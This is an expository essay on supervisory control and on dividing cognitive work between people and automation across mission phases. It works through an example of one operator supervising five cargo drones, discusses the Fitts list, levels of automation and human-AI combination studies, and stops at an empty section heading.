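# Supervisory control of autonomous systems: dividing cognitive work between people and machines across mission phases

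## What supervisory control is, and what changes from one mission phase to the next

In supervisory control, a person sets the goals, a machine does the work through its own control loop, and the person watches and steps in when necessary. A control loop is the cycle in which a system measures what is happening, compares it with a target and corrects the difference, as a thermostat does. People run aircraft, ships, power stations, chemical plants, factory robots and drones this way. Researchers call the person in charge a supervisor, though the job title may be operator, flight coordinator or ship's master.

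Once a machine can run its own control loop, someone has to decide how much of the remaining work to hand over. A person, software or both together could plan the route, spot the fault or choose to turn back. Researchers call this choice function allocation and have argued about it since the early 1950s. It is difficult partly because a division of work that suits one stretch of a mission can be a poor one twenty minutes later.

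### A person, a computer and a task

Supervisory control grew out of space flight. A controller on Earth who directly steers a distant machine sees the effect of each command only after a delay, which can be minutes or even hours on a long flight. According to *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), the engineer Thomas Sheridan proposed dividing the control intelligence between the people on the ground and the spacecraft, so that people would send goals and constraints instead of individual movements. The arrangement also helped where there was no delay. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, Sheridan points to work from 1967 in which a remote arm had to react faster than its operator could, to avoid hitting things or dropping what it held.

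Sheridan's diagram of supervisory control has three parts: a person, a computer and a task. The person gives the computer commands through controls. The computer drives motors or other actuators that act on the task, reads sensors to find out what happened, and makes corrections. It also sends the person a summary through displays. The computer and task form an inner loop that runs all the time, while the person and computer form an outer loop that runs only now and then.

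Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, compare supervisory control to managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back a summary of the results. Sheridan and Hennessy also distinguish between a computer that deals with the person and one that deals with the task. One computer of the first kind can serve many of the second, which makes it possible in principle for one operator to supervise five drones in flight.

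Their report gives a strict definition and a looser one. In the strict sense, the computer itself closes the inner loop and can act on new information under a blanket authorisation, without asking, as when a drone senses a gust and corrects for it. In the looser sense, the computer need only turn a simple command into detailed actions, or raw data into a readable display, even if it never checks the result. A drone that plays back a stored sequence of motor commands meets only this looser definition. Sheridan and Hennessy note that the supervisor may be unable to tell which is happening, because everything reaches them through the same screen. The strict sense is the useful one for questions about who does what.

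Under manual control, the person closes the inner loop, moving the stick and watching the drone respond from one second to the next. Under full automation, nobody sets intermediate goals or steps in once the machine is running. Hawley and colleagues treat these as the two ends of a continuum and stress that a supervisor should still be able to return to manual control in particular situations. In Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example, which falls between the two ends, a lift operator sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reverses the closing doors.

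### Plan, teach, monitor, intervene, learn

Sheridan sorted the supervisor's work into five roles, which usually come in a fixed order. An operator sending supplies by drone, for example, first plans who gets water today and what the drone should avoid on the way. The operator then teaches the computer, which here means giving it instructions, such as a destination marked on a map and a height. While the drone flies, the operator monitors it and makes small adjustments. If it drifts towards a power line, the operator intervenes by sending a new instruction or taking the controls. Afterwards the operator learns from the flight and uses the lessons to improve the next plan.

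The roles form loops of different lengths. Monitoring is a very short loop of looking, adjusting and looking again. Intervening leads back to teaching, since a supervisor who has interrupted the machine normally has to give it something new to do. Learning leads back to planning, and that loop may take days. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, add that the amount of monitoring and intervening depends on how good the planning and teaching were. A supervisor who skips work before take-off tends to have to do it during the flight, when there is less time.

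The division into five functions is only a convenience. In a later note, *Automation*, Sheridan lists six, treating the diagnosis of problems as a separate function. The addition matters for drones because a supervisor can notice that one is off course without knowing why.

### Four stages of cognition

The five roles describe a job over time. To describe a single piece of thinking, most of the field uses a scheme from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. It has four stages:

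- taking in information, as when a camera or an operator picks up a vehicle near the landing place;
- analysing it, as when someone works out that the vehicle is an ambulance from the receiving unit;
- deciding, as when the operator chooses to land anyway;
- carrying out the decision, as when the drone descends.

A machine can do a lot at one stage and little at the next. For example, software might detect the vehicle and fly the descent but leave everything in between to the operator. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan place most of a military supervisor's dealings with automation in the two middle stages, analysis and decision. These stages are also the hardest to observe from outside, which is one reason people disagree about how to divide them.

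### Awareness, workload and who answers for the result

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) gives the standard definition, by the engineer Mica Endsley, which has three levels: perceiving the relevant things, understanding what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. For example, a drone operator perceives that the battery is at 40 per cent, understands that this is low for the distance flown, and projects that the drone will not get home. It is common and dangerous for an operator to reach only the first level, seeing the battery reading without realising what it means.

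Workload is the demand that a task makes on a person's mental capacity. It is high for an operator who is landing one drone while two others raise alarms. Cummings and her co-authors describe a curve in which performance is poor when workload is very low or very high and best somewhere in between. They concede that the position of the peak depends on the task, the training, the pace and much else, so the curve is more useful as a warning about the extremes than as a design tool. At the low end, Hawley and his co-authors cite vigilance research which found that even motivated people struggle to keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it.

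Authority is the power to carry out a task, and responsibility is being answerable for the outcome. On an airliner, the autopilot has authority over heading and altitude for most of the flight, while the crew remain responsible for everyone's safety. Designers can move authority to a machine by changing the software, but responsibility does not move with it, so a supervisor can end up answerable for an outcome they had no practical chance to influence.

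### In the loop and on the loop

A person is "in the loop" if the machine waits for their approval before each significant action, and "on the loop" if the machine goes ahead unless they stop it.

The American Patriot air-defence missile system can be run with the operator in the loop or on the loop. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve a launch. In automatic mode, the computer launches unless the operator vetoes the decision. These modes are only one step apart on the ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and a colleague drew up in 1978, but they differ greatly in use. Cummings and colleagues report that crews typically left Patriot in automatic mode, where they had about 15 seconds to reject a launch, and judge that too short to sort out the false targets that the radar was known to produce or to check by other means whether an aircraft was friendly. Such a crew is on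 the loop by definition, but the term doesn't establish whether they were supervising anything in those 15 seconds.

### What a mission phase is

A mission phase is a part of a mission with its own tasks, pace and risks. The usual phases of a drone flight are planning, launch, transit, the main task and recovery. For a power station, Sheridan and Hennessy distinguish starting and stopping, normal running, handling faults, and maintenance, and ask which of the supervisor's roles matter in each. Monitoring matters in all four, while planning matters mainly during starting and stopping.

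The division of work between person and machine can also shift with the phase, sometimes in an unexpected direction. In the nuclear plants that Sheridan and Hennessy describe, the most extreme abnormalities trigger the safety systems electronically, with no human decision. Operators deal with the follow-up, and they manage milder failures entirely by themselves. Time explains this division, not severity, because operators can discuss a slow leak before acting but have no time to do so when a reactor is in serious trouble.

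Time pressure, the first of four conditions that change between phases, affects both how quickly and how well people decide. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which airline pilots under time pressure made quicker but less accurate decisions because they did not use all the information they had. In another study they review, participants had limited time to choose which of several missiles in flight to redirect towards a new target. They often chose an adequate missile when a better one was available.

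Uncertainty also changes as the mission goes on, with new questions arising as earlier ones are resolved. A planner has good maps but doesn't know what the landing site will look like in half an hour. The operator who arrives there can see the site but must decide whether the figures at the tree line are the right soldiers.

The communication link between person and machine may be excellent at the launch site and poor at the destination. When the link is weak, the supervisor's information is out of date and commands take longer to reach the machine, as with spacecraft, though the distance is much shorter.

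How easily an error can be undone also depends on the mission phase. A bad route does no harm while it is still being planned, and a drone in transit can usually turn round, but a load left beside the wrong trench cannot be recovered.

Workload depends on these conditions. Cummings and her co-authors say it is well known that a drone bombing mission demands little of the operator during cruise and loiter and a great deal during approach and attack. An average over the whole flight would not accurately describe the workload in either set of phases.

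### One operator and five cargo drones

*Multi-drone control*, published by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine on 6 November 2026, describes a system that fits this pattern closely. The operator marks an area on a map, and software calculates routes for the whole group so that the drones do not collide. The drones take off one after another and fly to the area without GPS, which Russian forces jam. They all appear in a single interface, where the operator switches between them with one click and takes manual control only in the final minutes. One of the first units to use the system regularly, the Da Vinci Wolves battalion, doubled its cargo deliveries within a month. The ministry does not report the starting figure, the number of drones lost or the number of crews, so although the doubling is good evidence that the arrangement works at the front, it is weak evidence about which part of it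 helped.

The ministry does not give a group size either, but five drones is a reasonable one. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* reports that the Ukrainian drone unit Lasar's Group assigns up to five bomber drones to one pilot. The targets lie 35 to 60 kilometres away, more than 25 minutes' flight in each direction, and the pilot connects for only a few minutes to line up each strike.

Combining the two gives a mission with one operator, five cargo drones and five phases. Suppose the drones take off four minutes apart, need 25 minutes to reach the front, and each require three minutes of manual flying on arrival. Half an hour after the first take-off, drone one is on its way home, the operator is landing drone two, and the other three are still outbound. Each drone moves through the phases on its own schedule, so the operator has to supervise several phases at once. Choices in one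 phase also create work in another. If the operator shortens the gap between take-offs to two minutes, the drones arrive faster than one person can land them, and the fifth has to wait four minutes over the front line.

Conditions differ sharply between phases. During planning there is time to think, and mistakes are still easy to fix. Launch is brief and happens close to the crew, where the link is good and the crew can keep a drone on the ground if they have doubts about it. Transit is long and quiet. The ministry credits secure communications with keeping the drones oriented under jamming, which suggests that a broken link in this phase could disorient the drones as well as cut off the operator's view. On the way home the cargo no longer matters, but each minute of delay drains the battery and leaves fewer places to land.

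Delivery is the hard phase because the radio link can fail just when the ministry's system hands control to the person, a problem the ministry's description leaves out. In *Orion unit begins testing Vampire drone control from any point on planet*, Ukrainian crews who fly supplies across the Oskil River explain that an ordinary radio signal weakens beyond the radio horizon, and that the operator may lose the drone altogether when it descends to deliver accurately. The Orion unit responded by controlling its drones by satellite internet, and one operator more than 1,100 kilometres from the front completed a delivery that way. Without such a link, the operator may have the poorest view of the mission during delivery, when a human eye is most needed.

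The mission contains eleven tasks that require some thinking, whoever or whatever does it:

| No. | Phase | Task | Main stage of cognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planning | Choose the delivery points and who gets supplies first | Deciding |
| 2 | Planning | Judge where jamming, weather or enemy fire makes flying too risky | Analysing |
| 3 | Planning | Work out five routes that do not cross at the same moment | Deciding |
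| 4 | Launch | Judge whether each drone is fit to fly with its load | Analysing |
| 5 | Transit | Keep track of the position and condition of all five drones | Taking in information |
| 6 | Transit | Find out why a drone has left its route or is losing power | Analysing |
| 7 | Transit | Reroute a drone, hold it or call it back | Deciding |
| 8 | Delivery | Confirm that the landing place is the right one and is clear | Analysing |
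| 9 | Delivery | Commit to the landing or break it off | Deciding |
| 10 | Delivery | Fly the last stretch and set down the load | Carrying out |
| 11 | Recovery | Choose where and in what order the drones land | Deciding |

The ministry's account is clear about who does three of these tasks. The operator picks the area (at least part of task 1), software works out the routes (task 3), and the operator flies the last stretch (task 10). The account does not specify who recognizes that a drone is in trouble, who calls it back, or who commits to a landing, though the operator presumably commits to the landing, being at the controls by then. These unassigned tasks combine uncertainty with irreversible errors, and the main schools of thought on function allocation disagree about who should do them.

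## The view that each task should go to whoever does it better

The oldest way to assign a task is to ask who does it better. Ten American psychologists tried this for air traffic control at a time when computers ran on vacuum tubes. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, listed six abilities in which people seemed to surpass machines and five in which machines seemed to surpass people:

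| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Recognising patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
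| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Inductive reasoning means drawing a general rule from many particular cases. Deductive reasoning means working out what follows from rules already given.

Some entries rested on measurements. Experimenters had blindfolded and disoriented pilots in the air, then shown them their instruments, and the pilots took about a second and a half to start levelling the aircraft. An autopilot would have responded much faster. The psychologists admitted that other claims rested on informed opinion. Their evidence that people might cope better with overload was that automatic telephone exchanges had broken down completely in disasters, when human operators would probably have got a few calls through.

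They compared people with "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what later machines would do. They also doubted that people could watch an automatic system for hours and take over when it failed, and suggested that machines should monitor people instead.

### Comparison and leftovers

Fitts's principle is easy to confuse with a cruder one, in which designers automate everything they can and leave the rest to people. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, calls Fitts's principle comparison allocation and the cruder one leftover allocation. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) made leftover allocation notorious. She observed that designers who think the operator unreliable try to eliminate the job, but still leave the operator the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in their retelling in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, add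 that designers often leave operators these tasks without adequate support.

In 1951 the two principles gave much the same result, because machines could not do most of the tasks on the human side of the list. The results differ when a machine can do a task, but less well than a person. Suppose software could land a cargo drone unaided but put one load in ten in the wrong place, while a practised operator misplaced one in fifty. A designer following the leftover principle would give the landing to the software, while one following Fitts would keep the operator.

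### Why the list has lasted

De Winter and Dodou (2011) give the fullest defence of this view in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. They treat the list as a scientific theory that explains which tasks designers automate, and judge it by six criteria: plausibility, explanatory adequacy, interpretability, simplicity, descriptive adequacy and generalisability.

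They concede that the list leaves out fatigue, job satisfaction, cost, safety and many other factors, but answer that a model that includes everything is hard to use anywhere. One later model estimates a car driver's workload from the driver's age, the speed and the curve of the road to determine when to show messages, and they doubt that its calculations would hold outside the laboratory. The list is cruder but captures what they regard as the main regularity of automation, that machines take over the jobs they do better. In most working systems, machines collect the data and run the controls while people diagnose, plan and decide. A 1997 review of practitioners' opinions found that the list and its variants were still the most widely used technique for allocating functions.

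This is a better explanation of the list's survival than a reason to follow it, because designers can behave predictably and still design badly. The match with practice also doesn't show that designers compared people with machines. If they had automated whatever they could and left the rest to people, machines would still have ended up handling the controls and people the diagnosis. Fitts himself later criticised the exercise, writing in 1962 that he "fell into the trap of trying to make a list" and calling the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

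A better argument for the principle is that designers have to decide whether to automate each task. An engineer either builds a route planner into the drones' software or leaves it out. It is sensible to ask first whether the software or a person plans routes better, and a trial can settle that question.

### The list and the five cargo drones

The list clearly assigns four of the eleven tasks in the example mission. Choosing who gets supplies first (task 1) takes judgement, so it goes to the operator. Working out five routes that do not cross (task 3) is calculation, and keeping track of five drones (task 5) means doing routine work on several things at once, so both go to software. Flying the last stretch (task 10) also goes to software because it needs quick, smooth, precise control. The Ukrainian ministry's system matches the list on tasks 1 and 3 but not on task 10, where the operator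 takes the controls.

This is probably because flying the last stretch is hard to separate from checking the landing place and deciding whether to land (tasks 8 and 9), which require pattern recognition and judgement. An operator who has to be ready to break off the landing at any moment may as well be flying. Fitts's method assigns tasks one at a time and can't record that some belong together.

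Each of the other seven tasks has features that favour the person and features that favour the machine. Finding out why a drone has left its route (task 6) is inductive reasoning and so a job for the operator, unless three drones go astray together. Judging whether a drone is fit to fly (task 4) combines routine readings of battery and weight with noticing that a strap looks wrong. The list favours the human eye for checking the landing place, but the operator would see it over a radio link that may fade as the drone descends, while software on board would have the camera's full picture. Fitts and colleagues wrote that the best-informed person should decide, close to where the information arises. They meant this rule for dividing work between pilots and ground controllers, but it is useful here too. Applied to the drones, it could favour the software even if a person with the same picture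 would do better.

There is also only one operator. If that person were better than the software at diagnosing faults, rerouting, checking sites and landing, they would get all four jobs under Fitts's rule, and half an hour into the mission they would have one drone to land and three more on the way. When the operator's time is this scarce, it should go to the tasks where their advantage over the software is largest, even though this leaves the software with some tasks the operator would do better.

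Even a simple comparison of people and machines requires data, which Sheridan, quoted by Inagaki, objects are mostly unavailable and depend on context. Fitts and his co-authors had called for research to supply the data, but Jamieson and Skraaning note that the field still lacked them when Harold Price reviewed it in 1985. A drone unit could collect its own data by recording how often the operator and the software each misjudge a landing site, but it would need separate counts for night, snow and a weak communications link.

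### Jordan's objection: people and machines are not comparable

The psychologist Nehemiah Jordan accepted the facts on the list but objected to comparing people with machines. To make that comparison, an engineer has to describe the person's work in machine terms, such as speed, storage and error rate. Jordan argued in 1963 that machines can replace people to the extent that the two are comparable, so the method leads to designing people out of the system. He wanted designers to treat people and machines as complementary, each supplying what the other lacks.

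De Winter and Dodou reply that the list always included abilities nobody could describe mechanically, such as judgement. But this defence fails once someone builds a machine with those abilities, and Fitts had already given it up. In 1962 he wrote that failing to build a machine as good as a person at some function only shows our ignorance of psychology. De Winter and Dodou's stronger reply is that calling people and machines "complementary" doesn't help an engineer decide whether to automate the route planning, and is too vague to test. Later researchers have tried to make the idea more definite by designing systems in which people and machines support each other.

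Hollnagel and Dekker renew Jordan's charge, saying that engineers have always compared people with machines on technology's terms, which rarely favour people. They trace the habit to Fitts and, as evidence, quote him as saying that "we have hardly attempted to improve the worker himself". But the words come from a nineteenth-century mechanics textbook, which the foreword to the 1951 volume quotes to illustrate an outlook that psychologists were abandoning in favour of fitting machines to people. The mistake doesn't invalidate their objection, but it gives de Winter and Dodou some grounds for agreeing with an earlier complaint that people cite the volume more often than they read it.

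### Dekker and Woods's objection: automation changes the work

Lists of this kind are nicknamed MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argue that such lists cannot work because they treat automation as a substitute for a piece of human labour. In their view, automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They would replace the question of which tasks go to people and which to machines with "How do we make them get along together?"

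Hollnagel and Dekker give an example from heart surgery. New equipment for monitoring patients on bypass could not show rapid changes in blood pressure usefully until technicians had set it up. Before each operation, they had to plug in the cables, label the channels, zero the sensors, assign the channels to a particular window and call up that window. Comparing the abilities of people and monitors would not have revealed this work, because the new equipment created it.

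Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, make a similar argument using the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. The autopilot was following a satellite receiver that had lost its signal and was only estimating the ship's position. After handing over the steering, the crew had to notice such a failure, which takes a different skill. In the drone mission, an operator who gives up route planning likewise has to judge whether a route they did not plan is sensible.

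In their defence of the 1951 volume, de Winter and Dodou point out that its authors foresaw many of these problems, warning, for instance, that a pilot who relies on the autopilot may lose skill in manual flying. This is to the authors' credit, but it doesn't defend the list, which contains none of these warnings. De Winter and Dodou also make a practical reply, taken from Gavan Lintern, that anyone who wants to work with engineers has to keep asking who does what. That seems right, and it is compatible with most of what Dekker and Woods say. A unit could divide the tasks by comparing operator and machine, fly for a month, and then look at what the operator spends time on.

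### The objection that the list goes out of date

Machines can now do things that Fitts and his colleagues used in 1951 to illustrate human abilities. Their example of perception was that people recognise their own car in any light, from any angle and under any amount of dust. Image-recognition software can now do this. To illustrate flexibility, they asked readers to think how many ways there were to write the paragraph in front of them, and a language model can now produce as many versions as anyone wants. They also reported that nobody had built a machine capable of inductive reasoning, but machine learning, which underlies both kinds of software, is induction from large numbers of examples.

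AI systems of 2026 can also recall relevant facts from enormous amounts of text and, when one approach to a problem fails, try another that no programmer specified. Judgement is harder to assess. Fitts and his co-authors used the word to mean the ability to draw on similar cases in a new kind of emergency. AI models do this on many problems, but that doesn't establish whether AI mission planners do it reliably enough to run a mission.

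The machine's side of the 1951 list is also out of date. It reflects an expectation that machines would give uniform responses, whereas a language model may give different answers to the same question.

De Winter and Dodou conceded in 2011 that some of the eleven statements might no longer hold. They thought the general picture was still right because the strong AI promised in the 1960s had not arrived, and people in highly automated systems still did the pattern recognition, inductive reasoning and improvising. That argument no longer works. Designers can still apply the principle by repeating the comparison whenever machines improve, but each repetition is likely to leave the operator with less to do. Fitts's rule sets no limit on this, which is roughly what worried Jordan.

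### Whether people and AI together beat the better of the two

Fitts's rule gives each task to one performer, while Jordan's idea of complementarity suggests that two together might do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled experiments on this question in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* From 5,126 papers, they kept 74 that met their criteria, which included reporting how well people and AI each did alone and how well they did together. These papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, contained 106 experiments and 370 measured effects.

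The results are in Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations so that different tasks can go on one scale. Here a positive figure means that the combination beat whichever partner was better alone:

| Experiments | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Deciding between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
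| People better than AI alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Sub-tasks divided in advance | +0.22 | −0.42 to +0.87 |

Combinations beat people working alone by 0.64, but on average they did worse than the stronger partner would have done alone. The gain on creation tasks could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 effects, but the difference between creation and decision tasks is statistically significant.

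How well people and AI performed together depended heavily on which was better alone. In one set of experiments, the AI was 73 per cent accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. People scored 55 per cent on the reviews, and the combination reached 69 per cent, below the AI alone. On the birds, people scored 81 per cent, and the combination reached 90 per cent, above either alone. A person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues studied, and the researchers suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine.

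Fitts's rule therefore worked well where AI was stronger, because adding a person made the results worse, but badly where people were stronger, because people and AI together did better than either alone. If the drones' software became better than the operator at recognising a safe landing place, requiring the operator's approval might make the decision less accurate.

There is little evidence on dividing a job between a person and an AI. In most of the decision experiments, each made the whole decision. Only three of the 106 experiments split the work into sub-tasks beforehand. Those three showed an average gain, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be a sizeable loss. An article from MIT Sloan, the authors' business school, has the heading "Combinations work when humans, AI do what they do best". As advice on dividing tasks, that heading rests on those three experiments.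 The analysis also excludes any job that neither partner can do alone, which may well include flying five cargo drones at once.

All these systems date from mid-2023 or earlier. AI has since overtaken people at more kinds of decisions, so if the earlier pattern still holds, giving a person the final say now does harm more often. Only experiments with current systems could show whether this is true.

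In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025, revised August 2026) reanalysed the same 74 papers and suggest that the poor results are partly due to how researchers ran the experiments. The typical study gave people a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether they had been right. In the ten papers with feedback, combinations came out 0.12 ahead of the better partner, compared with 0.17 behind in those without it, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its answers, with combinations 0.30 ahead with feedback and 0.31 behind without it. No study deliberately varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain these results. The papers also tested older AI systems.

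Drone operators get more reliable feedback on some mistakes than on others. If a load lands beside the wrong trench, the soldiers waiting for it will soon complain. But if the operator calls off a landing because the software wrongly reported an obstacle, there may be nobody at the site to point out the mistake.

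## The view that designers should choose a level of automation for each stage of thinking

An operator and software can share a task in many ways, whereas Fitts's rule assigns it to one or the other. A drone's software could list possible landing places and let the operator choose, pick one and wait for approval, or land the drone and report afterwards. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) ranked such arrangements in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, from a computer that gives no help to one that acts without any human involvement.

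### Ten levels for work under the sea

Sheridan and Verplank were reviewing, under a US Navy contract, how people remotely control undersea vehicles fitted with cameras and mechanical arms. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody could yet build a robot that did unfamiliar jobs alone, so the practical course was to add a modest computer to a vehicle that a person still ran. An experimental arm at their MIT laboratory could take a nut off a bolt by turning it, tugging, and starting again if it didn't come off, but an operator had to tell the arm which nut to remove.

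In *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan later explained that the levels countered a popular notion that a system either was automated or was not. Most researchers now cite a shortened version from 2000:

| Level | Who suggests what to do | Who decides | When the person hears about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person | The person | Does everything |
| 2 | The computer lists all the options | The person | Before the action |
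| 3 | The computer narrows them to a few | The person | Before the action |
| 4 | The computer recommends one | The person | Before the action |
| 5 | The computer recommends one | The person, whose approval the computer needs before it acts | Before the action |
| 6 | The computer | The computer, unless the person vetoes it in a limited time | Before the action |
| 7 | The computer | The computer | Afterwards, always |
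| 8 | The computer | The computer | Afterwards, on request |
| 9 | The computer | The computer | Afterwards, if the computer chooses |
| 10 | The computer | The computer | Never |

The steps between levels are very uneven. Going from level 5 to level 6, the step between Patriot's two modes, moves the operator from in the loop to on the loop. From level 7 upwards, the computer always decides and only the reporting changes. The numbers therefore show only the order of the levels, so level 8 isn't twice as automated as level 4.

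The scale also leaves out most of what happens before a decision. Two drones might both be at level 5, waiting for approval to land, even though one operator has searched the video for people and vehicles and the other has seen only a green tick from the software.

### A separate level for each stage

Parasuraman and colleagues addressed this gap by giving each of the four stages of cognition its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. They offered the model as an "objective basis" for deciding what to automate and how much, and they included a procedure for using it.

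The designer starts by proposing which stages of a function to automate, and at what level. The designer then predicts how this would affect the person's workload, situation awareness, complacency (failing to check a machine because it is usually right) and loss of skill through lack of practice. If the predicted effects are bad, the designer changes the level. If they are acceptable, the designer considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be. After any further change, the designer predicts the effects on the person again.

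Designers who follow the procedure judge a level of automation mainly by these effects on the person, which Fitts's list left out. They may choose a low level for a task that software does better than the operator, because a higher level would leave the operator unable to do the next task.

### Choosing a drop point

Task 1 in the example mission includes choosing the drop point, the exact place where a drone leaves its load. The choice relies on maps, recent aerial pictures and requests from units. Software can collect this information, and a person copying it by hand would mostly add errors, so the designer sets a high level of automation for this first stage. For analysis, software marks slopes, trees and recent shelling on the map, and the operator judges what they mean for a landing. For the decision, suppose the designer proposes level 5, with software recommending one place and the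 operator approving it.

If choosing a place properly takes two minutes, approving recommendations saves about ten minutes over five drones, but it saves them during planning, when time is least scarce. The resulting loss of situation awareness does more harm later in the mission. Some 25 minutes after take-off, the operator has to recognise the place through a drone's camera, and will probably do this better after comparing three sites on the map than after just approving a recommendation. Operators are also likely to become complacent. If the software is right nineteen times in twenty, few will keep checking carefully for the one error, and those who stop checking will get worse at choosing. The designer therefore lowers the automation of this decision to level 3, where software offers a few places and the operator picks one.

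Reliability and the consequences of an error support the lower level. The software has no record of a platoon that moved an hour ago without reporting it, and nobody can recover a misplaced load. Those two criteria might even favor level 2, but the operator would then have to review a complete list of every usable patch of open field. On a second pass through the procedure, the designer returns to level 3 to reduce this workload and adds a rule that the operator confirms the place with the receiving unit. Sending the coordinates to the drone can be fully automatic, since an operator retyping them could easily swap two digits.

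### Avoiding collisions

The planned routes keep the drones apart, but wind or jamming can push one off its route. If all five use the same corridor in both directions, each pair meets head-on once, which makes ten meetings. On the example mission's timetable, all ten fall within about twelve minutes, and during four of them the operator is busy landing another drone. If two drones flying at 15 metres a second detect each other at 150 metres, they have five seconds to avoid a collision.

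At level 5, the drones would collide while waiting for approval. Level 6 would give the operator a third of the time that Patriot crews had for a veto. Level 7 is the lowest that works, so the drones swerve and then report it. Situation awareness is a reason not to go higher, because an operator who isn't told about the swerve may waste time wondering why drone four has left its route. The report should be a small mark on the map, since an alarm could disrupt a landing. Complacency and loss of skill matter less here than they did for the drop point, because no operator could reliably do this job in five seconds.

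A missed detection is much worse than a false alarm. A drone that swerves for a bird wastes a little battery, but if it fails to detect another drone, both may be destroyed in a collision. The designer should therefore accept a good many false alarms, and could also send outbound and homebound drones at different heights so that avoiding collisions depends less on the sensors.

The procedure gives this profile:

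| Stage | Choosing a drop point | Avoiding collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Taking in information | High: software gathers requests, maps and pictures | Full: drones sense and exchange positions |
| Analysing | Medium: software marks hazards, the operator weighs them | Full: software predicts how close the drones will pass |
| Deciding | Level 3: software offers a few places, the operator picks | Level 7: drones choose a manoeuvre and report it afterwards |
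| Carrying out | Full: software sends the coordinates | Full: drones swerve |

Another designer could follow the same steps and get a different profile, because the procedure has no rule for weighing workload against loss of awareness. The drop point also went from level 5 to level 3 largely because of a guess about what operators remember. The model's value depends on how well people can make such predictions.

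### Whether the levels predict anything

The engineer David Kaber, who drew up an influential set of levels of automation with Mica Endsley in 1999, opened a debate about this approach in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. He conceded that experiments on levels had given conflicting results, and that models based on human information processing might not describe what people do in complex systems. He proposed describing the levels in more detail. According to the summary in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019), each level should come with an account of how people perform, how hard they work and how aware they are, both in normal operation and when something goes wrong.

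His example was the scale for self-driving cars published by the engineering body SAE. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Kaber thought Level 3, at which the car drives itself under certain conditions, should involve the driver more in navigating, watching the road and monitoring the system than the SAE definition does.

Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that adding detail would not fix a faulty concept. Kaber had defended the levels as "handy" and as the best researchers could offer designers. Jamieson and Skraaning questioned how handy a model could be if it predicted badly, and noted that it was still in its infancy after 65 years.

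Supporters of this view relied mainly on a 2014 analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues, which pooled 18 experiments. With more automation, people performed better on routine work and had less workload, but they performed worse when the automation failed. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning reviewed those four and one of their own with licensed nuclear operators. As automation increased, routine performance improved among airline pilots and got worse among military personnel planning routes for unmanned aircraft. They recorded no trend in routine performance for air traffic controllers, a second military group or the nuclear operators. No group lost situation awareness as automation increased, and the nuclear operators gained some.

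The route-planning experiment most resembles the case of the five cargo drones, and its results went against the model, although the participants were working outside their own specialities. The zeros are weaker evidence because the method counts any difference that is not statistically significant as a tie. A small experiment can therefore score zero either because the levels of automation made no difference or because it had too few participants to detect one.

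Jamieson and Skraaning published a fuller study of nuclear operators in 2019. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, on the other side of the debate, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that eight crews in each condition might be too few. They also objected that the measure of situation awareness showed whether operators knew which readings were important, but not whether they knew what the readings currently were.

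They also quoted Jamieson and Skraaning's statement that the study didn't measure routine performance. Its description matches that of the experiment in the 2018 comparison. If they are the same, the comparison's zero for routine performance should be removed. That would leave four studies, with one in favour of the model, one against it and two without a clear result. Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how far the laboratory findings apply to complex real work. On this evidence, the procedure's predictions for a drone crew are hypotheses that need to be tested on that crew.

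### Whether designers find the levels useful

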